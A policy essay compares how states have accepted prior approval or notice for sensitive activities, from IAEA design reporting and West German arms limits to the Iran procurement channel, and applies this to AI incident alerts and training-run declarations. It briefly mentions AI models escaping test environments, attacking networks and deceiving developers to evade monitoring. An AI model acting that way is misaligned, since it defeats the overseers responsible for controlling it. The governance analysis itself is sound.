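INFCIRC/153 requires a state to provide design information "as early as possible" before it brings nuclear material into a new facility. The exact deadline is in Code 3.1 of a technical annex that each state agrees with the Agency. The original 1976 version of Code 3.1 normally required a state to report no later than 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived.

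If a plant took six years to build, that deadline allowed a state to keep it secret for the first five and a half. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much nuclear work Iraq had hidden, and in February 1992 the Agency's Board called for earlier reporting. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must tell the Agency as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorizes construction, and then supply more detail as the design develops.

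| | Article XII project | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the Agency learns of the design | Before it approves the project | Normally at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives | From the decision to build onwards |
| What the Agency may do | Approve or refuse the design | Examine and verify it | Examine and verify it |
| What follows if the Agency does not respond | No approval | The state may proceed | The state may proceed |

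The modified code thus requires much earlier notice but does not revive prior approval. Even so, it has caused one of the Agency's longest disputes. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not accepted the modified code, so it could argue that it had not yet been required to report the plant. It accepted the code in February 2003, the last country with significant nuclear activities to do so.

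In March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. The Agency replied that neither side could change the annex alone and that the agreement had no mechanism for suspending part of it. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, which it had been building inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran maintained that it had reported the plant earlier than required, but the Agency considered the disclosure years late.

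The legal position is less clear than either side has suggested. In March 2009 the Agency's legal adviser told the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its obligations under the annex, but found it difficult to conclude that reporting under the older deadline was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021.

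It matters here whether a state discloses before or after the act, and how long before, because early notice gives other governments years to apply pressure, impose sanctions, sabotage equipment or plan an attack. Iran told the Agency in 2009 that it had built Fordow as a reserve site because of military threats against Natanz. Israel and the United States bombed both sites in June 2025, when the Agency already knew about them. For Iran, a disclosure rule that gave nobody a veto could still have a very high sovereignty cost, because someone might use the information to destroy the plant.

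The same facts fit a less sympathetic explanation, that Iran wanted to keep open the option of making weapons material in secret. A small enrichment plant inside a mountain would suit that purpose just as well as protection from bombing. The timing in 2007 suggests a third motive, retaliation for sanctions. Retaliation can explain why Iran suspended the rule that month, but not why it had resisted the rule for a decade before any such sanctions existed.

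### Permission to photograph a country from space

Outside weapons control, states have argued over prior approval for satellite images of the Earth. The United States launched the first Landsat satellite in July 1972, and its pictures were useful for finding minerals, judging harvests and mapping forests. Governments that owned no satellites feared that foreign companies would learn more about their natural resources than they did, and would use that knowledge in negotiations over mining rights or crop prices.

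In 1974 Argentina and Brazil, with support from other Latin American countries, proposed a treaty in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space that would require a state to get another's consent before surveying its natural resources from space. France and the Soviet Union suggested a weaker rule that would let states take the pictures but require consent before they published information on another country's resources or passed it on. The Soviet Union later focused on restricting sharper images, and a 1978 convention among socialist states barred members from disclosing images with a resolution finer than 50 metres without the consent of the country shown.

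The United States opposed any right of consent. A single Landsat picture covers an area about 185 kilometres across, so it can show several countries. If it shows three, and each independently agrees to publication 90% of the time, all three will agree about 73% of the time. A publisher could cut out the part showing a country that refuses, but a map of a river basin or a locust swarm is much less useful with a piece missing.

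The General Assembly adopted 15 principles on remote sensing in December 1986 without a vote. They do not require a state's consent before others take or distribute images of its territory. That state is entitled to obtain the data on a non-discriminatory basis and at reasonable cost, and may ask the state operating the satellite for consultations. Satellite operators must also respect other states' sovereignty over their natural resources and not harm their legitimate interests. The principles are not a treaty, and they do not cover spy satellites because they apply only to sensing for environmental protection, land use and resource management.

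The countries in the pictures were losing control over information about their territory, but a right of consent would have let dozens of governments interfere with a satellite operator's work. The United States refused because any one of those governments could have stopped the act by withholding its consent.

Bargaining power explains the outcome at least as well. The committee worked by consensus, and satellite operators were already taking pictures and could continue until the members agreed. Delay therefore favoured the opponents of a right of consent, while its supporters had to persuade every member. French policy also changed with French interests. By the time the General Assembly adopted the principles, France had launched its own SPOT satellite and was selling images with a resolution of ten metres.

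## Prior approval that states accepted, and on what terms

In October 1954 West Germany agreed not to build guided missiles, strategic bombers or large warships unless a group of other governments approved. States have accepted prior approval in a few other cases. Japan needed American consent to extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel, countries selling nuclear-related goods to Iran needed the Security Council's approval, and Russia had to ask the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention before it could convert old weapons plants to civilian work. Most of these governments wanted an exception to a ban that already applied to them, and they were not obviously more trusting than the governments that opposed the Baruch Plan.

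### The German arms limits of 1954

In the early 1950s the Western powers wanted German troops to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union. But the last German army had occupied most of Germany's western neighbours, and they feared a new one. The first proposed solution was a 1952 treaty to merge the armies of six countries into a European Defence Community. It would have barred every member, France included, from producing arms without a licence from a common executive. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, for many reasons besides the arms licences, especially the loss of a national army.

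Nine governments met in London a month later to find a replacement. The US State Department's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* (1954) shows how hard it was to agree on rules for everyone. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Beyen, warned that no Dutch government or parliament would ever accept a majority verdict "on such an issue". Belgium's Paul-Henri Spaak suggested that all the continental members give up certain categories of weapon unless their joint organization authorized them.

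Chancellor Konrad Adenauer broke the deadlock by offering limits that applied only to West Germany. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that this "voluntary renunciation" had solved a problem for which nobody could see another acceptable solution, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of British parliamentary debates. In return, Adenauer got the end of the occupation, membership of the alliance that became the Western European Union (WEU), and a recommendation that NATO admit West Germany, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conference. The promise was not entirely voluntary, because West Germany was still occupied, but even a restricted right to make major weapons was a gain, since the occupiers had not allowed it to make any.

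The promise had two parts, which German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) reproduces. West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and no vote could relax this. It also would not make long-range or guided missiles, influence mines (naval mines that a passing ship sets off without touching them), warships above 3,000 tons, submarines above 350 tons or strategic bombers. The WEU's council could shorten this second list in three steps:

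1. NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended the change because the armed forces needed it.
2. The German government asked for it.
3. The council approved it by a two-thirds majority.

The council had seven members, so if all of them voted, Germany needed five votes, including its own. France could not block a request alone, but any three governments could do so together. The United States had no seat on the council, but NATO's supreme commander has always been an American officer, so in practice Washington could stop a request before the council saw it. The protocol set no deadline, so the ban continued if nobody acted.

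By December 1959 Germany had made three requests and the council had granted all of them, according to Hansard (1959). Later decisions went the same way:

| Date | What the council allowed |
|---|---|
| May 1958 | Guided anti-tank missiles |
| October 1958 | One training ship of 4,800 to 5,000 tons |
| October 1959 | Surface-to-air and air-to-air missiles for air defence |
| May 1961 | Eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons, auxiliary ships of the same size, and influence mines |
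| July 1980 | Warships of any kind |
| June 1984 | Long-range missiles and strategic bombers |

Hansard (1961) gives the terms for the destroyers. The council amended the warship limits five times between 1958 and 1973 and later cancelled them unanimously (Hansard, 1980). The press release on the final decision, reprinted in a French Senate report, described the remaining limits as outdated. The controls on atomic, biological and chemical weapons stayed in place.

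This record of approvals is weak evidence of how much the promise burdened Germany, because Germany had no reason to ask for a weapon that the supreme commander would not recommend. Germany's access to substitutes is better evidence that the burden was modest. The promise covered only manufacture on German territory, and the German forces bought guided missiles from the United States throughout these years. German shipyards and aircraft makers probably bore more of the burden than the armed forces did.

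The treaty banned outright the weapons that Germany's neighbours feared most, with no way to request an exception. A ban restricts a state more than a licensing rule does, but it gives other governments less discretion. Both sides may have preferred that, because the neighbours did not have to worry about a future vote and Germany did not have to justify a request to them.

### American consent to reprocess nuclear fuel

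The United States supplied most of the enriched uranium for reactors outside the communist countries until the 1970s, and it attached conditions to its sales. A buyer usually needed American consent to reprocess the spent fuel, because the resulting plutonium could go into bombs. Since 1978, American law has required new cooperation agreements to include consent rights over both reprocessing and enrichment. These rights cover fuel from the United States and, under the 1978 law, fuel from elsewhere that a country burns in an American-supplied reactor.

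Japan had built a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura, north-east of Tokyo, and planned to reprocess American-supplied fuel there. Under a 1968 agreement, it could do so only after the two governments jointly determined that safeguards would work. The test was narrow, but it meant Japan needed American agreement before it could reprocess the fuel.

In April 1977, when the plant was almost complete, President Jimmy Carter announced a new policy on plutonium and opposed opening the plant. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) reports that his administration called the plant uneconomical but mainly feared the spread of bomb material. An American government paper held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, attributed the dispute to bad timing, because the new policy came just as Japan was finishing a plant that Washington had earlier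 encouraged. By the paper's estimate, Japan got 75% of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states, and it hoped that plutonium would make it less dependent on them. Costello quotes the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, recalling that Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the matter a "life or death" issue.

Mansfield feared for the alliance and took the matter up with Carter. The two governments settled in September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tons of spent fuel and would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*. Both countries would also put off decisions on the commercial use of plutonium in ordinary reactors during an international study of the fuel cycle, according to a note to Brzezinski (1977) in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The plant had a design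 capacity of about 210 tons a year, so 99 tons was less than a quarter of what it could handle in two years. But new plants rarely run at full capacity, so the limit may have mattered less than that fraction suggests.

Washington then gave its consent in short instalments. The two governments extended the 1977 terms to April 1981. In January 1981 Washington allowed another 50 tons, on condition that Japan took no steps towards a new reprocessing plant before June 1, as the US State Department's *State Department Telegram 010144 to US Embassy Japan* (1981) shows. The condition had nothing to do with whether safeguards would work at Tokai. Every renewal gave Washington a chance to ask for more, and Japan could not easily refuse with an expensive plant standing idle.

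The instalments also hurt the United States. By 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on nonproliferation, wanted to let Japan reprocess without asking each time, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. Smith worried that close allies saw America as an "unreliable" supplier. Mansfield called the controls a "thorn in the Japanese side" and wanted to remove them completely. Senator John Glenn objected to an exception for Japan. The Reagan administration relaxed control over the plant in October 1981 (National Security Archive, 2019).

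A new agreement took effect in July 1988 and gave Japan consent in advance for 30 years. Japan may reprocess American-supplied fuel at listed plants without a US decision on each batch. The United States can suspend its consent if it sees a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its national security. Since the first 30 years ended in 2018, either side has been able to end the agreement on six months' notice.

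Advance consent keeps the supplier's legal power but reverses the default. If Washington does nothing, Japan can now carry on, whereas before 1988 it had to stop. After 1988, an American president who wanted to stop Japan would have had to accuse an ally of endangering security, rather than just withhold a signature, as would have been enough to stop Tokai in 1977. The change greatly reduced the sovereignty cost for Japan and protected investors in later plants from policy changes in Washington.

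The United States has not offered these terms to every close ally. Its 2015 agreement with South Korea did not give general advance consent to reprocessing. Japan already had a working plant when it negotiated, which made refusal more awkward for Washington. Bargaining strength is only part of the explanation, because concern about North Korea also gave Washington a reason for caution.

### The Iran procurement channel

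Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Since 2006 the Security Council had banned countries from selling Iran most equipment useful for enrichment and reprocessing. The deal replaced this ban with a procurement channel, through which the Council could approve individual sales. According to *Joint Commission*, a text from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the channel covered nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

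The seller's government had to apply, not Iran. The main steps appear in EEAS's *Information on the Procurement Channel*, and the deal and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) fixed the deadlines:

1. The seller's government sent a proposal to the Security Council, which forwarded it to a working group of Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. An EU official coordinated the group.
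2. The members had 20 working days to object, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval.
3. If a member objected, any two members could refer the case within five working days to the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal. The Commission then had ten working days to approve the sale by consensus. Without that consensus, the recommendation was to refuse.
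4. The Security Council had five working days to reject the recommendation by a resolution. Otherwise the recommendation took effect.

The longest route therefore took about 50 working days, or ten weeks. This was a system of deemed approval, but one objection was usually enough to stop a sale, because the member that objected could also deny consensus in the Commission. If the Council stayed silent at the last step, a refusal stood just as an approval did. To overturn a refusal, a seller would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto.

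Sales to Iran were approved if no member objected, but the United States could still block any of them. Approval by default protects an applicant against delay and indifference, but not against a determined opponent when each member has a veto.

Many experts expected the channel to receive a flood of requests. By June 2018 it had received 37, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*. The official reports show what happened next. During the first half of 2018 the working group reviewed 13 proposals from three states, according to the UN Security Council (2018). The next report, also published by the UN Security Council, covers five new proposals and the outcome of the three that had been pending. Adding it to the institute's figures gives these totals:

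| | By June 2018 | After the next half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 24 | 28 |
| Refused | 3 | 4 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | 9 |
| Under review | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 42 |

The group approved 28 of the 32 proposals it decided, or 88%. Sellers withdrew another nine. If they did so because they expected a refusal, the success rate was 28 of 41, or 68%. The public figures do not show why the sellers withdrew, or how many companies decided not to apply.

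The United States left the deal in May 2018 and stopped attending the working group, so it lost its formal veto. It then restored its own sanctions, and from November of that year a company could face American penalties for many sales that the channel had approved. The sanctions proved more effective than the veto at stopping trade. In the second half of 2019 the group reviewed no new proposals, according to the UN Security Council (2019). The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) records that the group had by then held 99 meetings, 50 of them since the 2019 report, and had nothing under review.

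Britain, France and Germany ended the arrangement through another default in Resolution 2231. If a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. The three governments reported Iran on August 28, 2025, and by their account the old bans returned a month later and replaced the channel. Iran, Russia and China rejected this, but they regarded the whole resolution as having expired on October 18, 2025, so on either view the channel no longer exists.

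### Converting a chemical weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to destroy the plants where it once made chemical weapons. A member may ask to keep a plant for civilian work, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all members decides. If a member objects, the governments consult for up to 90 days. The conference then tries to reach consensus and, if it cannot, decides by a two-thirds majority.

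The owner must destroy all specialized weapons equipment, remove any special features of the buildings, and give inspectors unimpeded access for ten years after the conversion. If the conference does not approve the request, the owner must destroy the plant. A plant that was already doing civilian work when its owner joined could continue that work until the decision if the owner certified that it had disabled the weapons equipment and was no longer using it.

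Fourteen members declared 97 former production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, most of them in Russia. Nearly a quarter of the plants qualified as "exceptional" cases under the convention, so the members seem to have applied the test generously. They had little reason to be strict, since a stripped and heavily inspected plant is not much of a threat, and Russia was short of money and wanted to keep the jobs.

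Libya joined the convention in 2004 and wanted to make medicines at Rabta, a former weapons plant, but the rules had required all conversions to be complete by April 2003. The Executive Council recommended an amendment to let late joiners apply. Under the convention's procedure for technical changes, the amendment would pass if no member objected within 90 days. None did, and it took effect in January 2005. Members' silence counted as approval of the rule change, but they still had to make a decision on each plant.

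### How the terms compare

Britain also made an unusual promise about its own troops in the 1954 agreements that limited German arms.

| Who needed permission, and for what | From whom | What the state gained | What happened if nobody decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, to make listed conventional weapons | NATO's supreme commander, then two-thirds of the WEU council | An end to the occupation, and NATO membership | The ban continued |
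| Japan, to reprocess American-supplied fuel before 1988 | The United States | A supply of reactor fuel | Japan could not reprocess |
| Japan, for the same work since 1988 | The United States, in advance | The same, with more certainty | Japan may reprocess at listed plants |
| Sellers of nuclear-related goods to Iran | A working group in which each member could object, then the Security Council | Trade that the UN had banned | The sale could go ahead |
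| Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, to convert a former weapons plant | The conference of members | A plant they would otherwise have to destroy | They could not convert it |
| Britain, to withdraw its troops from the European mainland | The WEU's members, if a majority objected | French agreement to German rearmament | Britain could withdraw them |

### Do only weaker states accept it?

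These cases suggest that a state accepts prior approval when it is the weaker party, the activity is narrow, and it gets something in return that it could not have had otherwise. West Germany, Japan and Iran fit this pattern fairly well. All three needed something that stronger states controlled, much as a country without its own chip industry may need access to advanced AI chips. Most of their other decisions did not require approval. West Germany could raise an army, Japan could build reactors, and Iran did not need the Security Council's approval to import most civilian goods.

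What a state could lawfully do beforehand explains more about why it accepted prior approval than whether it got something in return. Governments seldom accept restrictions without gaining something they could not otherwise get, so any permission system they accept will appear to offer a benefit. West Germany could not make major weapons, Iran could not import the listed goods, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their plants. In those cases, prior approval gave a government more freedom than it had before. The Baruch Plan would have required permission for work that governments were already free to do.

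Russia had already decided to give up chemical weapons when it accepted the rules on chemical plants, and the rules applied equally to the United States and every other member. Russia would also have wanted a say over what others did with their old plants. Weakness does not explain its acceptance, since it had the world's largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, a veto in the Security Council and no occupying army.

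Allies have accepted the same kind of exchange for more important matters. The 1954 protocol on forces (UK Foreign Office, 1955) capped the troops that each WEU member placed under NATO command on the mainland in peacetime. To exceed its cap, a member needed the approval of all the others. France and Germany could therefore each veto an increase above the other's cap. France was not the weaker party, but it could keep additional troops under its own command, outside the cap.

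The United States also submitted to its allies' vetoes. From 1950 to 1994 it and its main allies ran a committee in Paris, COCOM, which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed the consent of all the others, and the United States applied for exceptions on behalf of American companies. It accepted its allies' vetoes because it wanted a veto over European and Japanese sales. COCOM was not based on a treaty, so a member could ignore a refusal without breaking international law.

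Britain's promise is the hardest to fit into the rule. In 1954 Britain was an occupying power with nuclear weapons, and it could station its troops wherever it liked. Yet it promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the European mainland and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of the WEU's members. No other member made such a promise. Eden called it a "formidable step" and said that the conference would have failed without it, because Germany's neighbours wanted British troops nearby if Germany was to rearm.

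Britain and Germany accepted control by the same council on the same day, but the terms were much more lenient for Britain, the stronger state. Suppose two of the other six members supported a request, two opposed it and two were undecided. A German request for a new weapon would have failed, with only three votes including Germany's own. A British withdrawal would have gone ahead, because it took four governments to stop one. Britain's promise also did not apply in "an acute overseas emergency", and the protocol did not specify who would decide whether there was one.

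Britain had little difficulty with the promise. In 1958 it agreed with the council to keep a reduced army of 55,000 in Germany (Hansard 1981). In July 1991, after the Cold War, the council considered much deeper cuts and simply "noted" them (Hansard 1992). It is hard to tell whether the other members could have stopped a withdrawal that Britain really wanted. But Britain did go to the council, and this gave its allies time to argue for a smaller cut.

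France accepted a more serious form of control but never had to submit to it. Under the 1954 protocol on armaments, once a continental member other than Germany began producing nuclear weapons on the mainland, the council would decide by majority vote how many it could keep there. The Netherlands signed the protocol three weeks after Beyen's warning about majority votes. It had no nuclear weapons programme, and in October 1954 France had not yet decided to build a bomb. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and then built an arsenal, but the council never set a limit on it. The provision stayed in the treaty until the members began leaving the protocol in 2010, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954).

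## Where AI incident alerts, training-run declarations and compute reports fall on the scale

The AI measures governments have agreed on so far limit sovereignty much less than the prior-approval requirements that West Germany and Japan accepted. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and in November six countries promised to share alerts about serious ones. Neither agreement lets anyone stop a training run. Some governments require AI developers to report large training runs or accidents to them, and these domestic rules are the closest existing model for an international declaration.

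### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After talks in New York on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

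President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and both governments issued statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement is almost identical, but it uses "AI" and says the next exchange will be in November, not by November.

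Neither statement goes much further. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

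The value of an AI incident alert depends heavily on who receives it. American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) consider what would happen if an AI system disrupted the network that controls a country's nuclear weapons, or started a military cyberattack. Leaders might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it. But finance and trade officials have run the AI talks so far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments are also working on crisis communications between their militaries, but under a separate memorandum. An alert that reaches a trade ministry might do as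 little good as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, which never reached the Russian radar crews.

The usual model for the channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that carry missile launch notices between Washington and Moscow. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the centers as open around the clock. Washington and Beijing have a poorer record with direct lines. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

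Neither government has published exit terms, so either could probably stop using the channel without notice. An earlier channel, the first AI dialogue between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By contrast, a government must give a year's warning before it stops sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

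The November talks added little to the plan for a channel. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He applied this at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations, which would exclude many decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The promise goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts what each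 military may do without requiring either to report anything.

The US administration accepted an alert channel and ruled out international control within days of each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. This fits the scale from notice to approval, though the channel was easy to accept because it has no defined duties.

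### The Paris Call

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on November 9, 2026. The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The six countries that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

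Signatories of the Paris Call promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadline. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Because companies signed for themselves, the Call could expose a state's secrets without that state's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share alerts with a group that includes six foreign governments but not the US government. If one of their models broke into a computer network, an accurate alert might describe a weakness that American intelligence agencies would rather keep secret. The US government could presumably tell the companies not to send the alert, since the Call is only a political promise.

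### When would a government send an alert?

An incident alert, unlike a launch notice, is sent after the trouble has begun. It gives the recipient no power over the sender, and it need not reveal much. To prevent a misunderstanding, it would be enough to say that a model has escaped its test environment and is attacking certain addresses, and that nobody ordered the attack. Explaining how the model got out would help a rival far more.

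A government deciding whether to send an alert has to compare two harms. If the alert would prevent any misunderstanding, it is worth sending when

chance the rival notices × chance it suspects an attack × harm from retaliation > harm from what the alert reveals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation would do 1,000 units of harm and that sending the alert would do 10 by revealing secrets. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing the incident, and a 5% chance of mistaking it for an attack if it does, the expected harm from silence is 40, so the government should send the alert. If the rival has only a 5% chance of noticing, the expected harm from silence falls to 2.5, so the government should stay silent.

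Governments would therefore have good reason to report incidents their rivals are likely to see anyway, much as they do with missile launches. They would have little reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory, though it might teach others the most about how to prevent another. A vague reporting trigger makes this worse because a government can decide that an embarrassing event did not qualify.

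The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the alert. A state could attack a rival's network and then report a runaway model. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He suggested designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. These would help the two sides exchange facts faster, but they would not show whether the sender of an alert was being honest.

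Governments may not know about an incident in time to warn a rival. A company will usually be the first to learn of an event like the one in July 2026, when some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the private sector a missing element of the US–China plan. To give a warning, a government first needs a rule that makes its own companies report incidents.

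### Three domestic reporting rules

The European Union, California and, for a time, the US federal government have each written such a rule.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US executive order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Training that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | A critical safety incident involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large computing cluster |
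| What the developer reports | That the model meets the threshold, with supporting information | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | Training plans, security measures and test results, or the cluster's location and capacity |
| Deadline | Two weeks | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Continuing reports |
| Recipient | European Commission | State emergency office, or a public safety authority in urgent cases | Federal government |
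| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of the three reporting duties makes a developer wait for an answer. The European two-week deadline for giving notice runs from when the model meets the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the main run begins, so they can give notice before training starts. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Act separately lets the Commission restrict a model's sale in Europe, but that power does not extend to training.

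The EU's AI Act already requires American companies that sell large models in Europe to tell an EU authority about them. The US government has no say in this, so the rule is in a small way an international training-run declaration. But a company can avoid it by keeping a model off the European market, much as a state could avoid the IAEA's approval of a reactor by doing without the agency's help. The Act also exempts AI made solely for military or national security purposes, which is the kind a rival government would most want to know about.

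SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is closer to an incident alert. It does not require developers to announce training runs. Its main contribution is a definition of a critical safety incident, with four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the parameters set by training), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
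- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The US–China channel has no public list of this kind. Washington and Beijing could not adopt California's unchanged, because its tests of death and injury would exclude an intrusion into a military network that harmed no one, which is the case most likely to cause a crisis. California's 15-day deadline suits a regulator trying to understand an accident, but even a 24-hour deadline would be too long for a leader with minutes to decide.

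President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a full declaration. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training of the largest models, who held the models' weights, and how those weights were protected. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second had to report its location and computing power. This second requirement is a compute report, which covers how much computing power a company or country has but not how it uses that power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finished the rule.

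These rules show that developers can estimate FLOP and report them on time. They are weaker evidence of what states would tell each other. Under these rules, a company reports to its own government, which already has legal power over it and usually wants it to succeed. A rival state could use the same report to compete with the company, steal from it or sabotage it.

### What one training run gives away

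Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the run gets 40% of their full speed for 100 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The run would pass the European threshold on its third day and California's on its 29th. At full speed, the cluster would just reach the level in the 2023 order.

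A rival can estimate the model's rough size from the total alone. Under the rule of thumb given earlier, training FLOP are about six times the parameters times the tokens of training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, the model would have about 1.7 trillion parameters. Many developers now use more data, and at 100 tokens per parameter it would have about 760 billion. The rival can therefore estimate the model's size to within a factor of two or so, but can't learn from the total which methods might make the model better than its size suggests.

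The dates also let a rival estimate the size of the cluster. Dividing the total compute by 100 days gives an average of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A rival who knows the type of chip, and guesses that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of full speed, can estimate that the cluster has between 80,000 and 133,000 of them. The end date also suggests when the developer might release the model.

Adding the site to the declaration lets the rival compare it with satellite images. A cluster of this size draws roughly 150 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. If the images point to 100,000 chips, the rival can calculate that the developer got 40% of the chips' full speed, a measure of engineering skill that companies keep secret. The rival also learns which building to infiltrate, hack or bomb. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow suggests that the site may be the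 most dangerous item in the report to disclose.

Coarser reports reveal much less. The table assumes that a rival knows the chip type and, if the report gives no dates, knows only that the run lasted between 30 and 180 days.

| What the state reports | Size of cluster a rival can infer |
|---|---|
| A total between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | 13,000 to 1.3 million chips |
| The exact total | 44,000 to 444,000 chips |
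| The exact total and the dates | 80,000 to 133,000 chips |
| The exact total, the dates and the site | Close to 100,000, with the help of satellite images |

Leaving out the dates widens the range from less than twofold to tenfold, and replacing the exact total with a band widens it to a hundredfold. Other governments can still learn from the band that a very large run took place, but not whether the next run was eight times larger, since both might fall in the same band.

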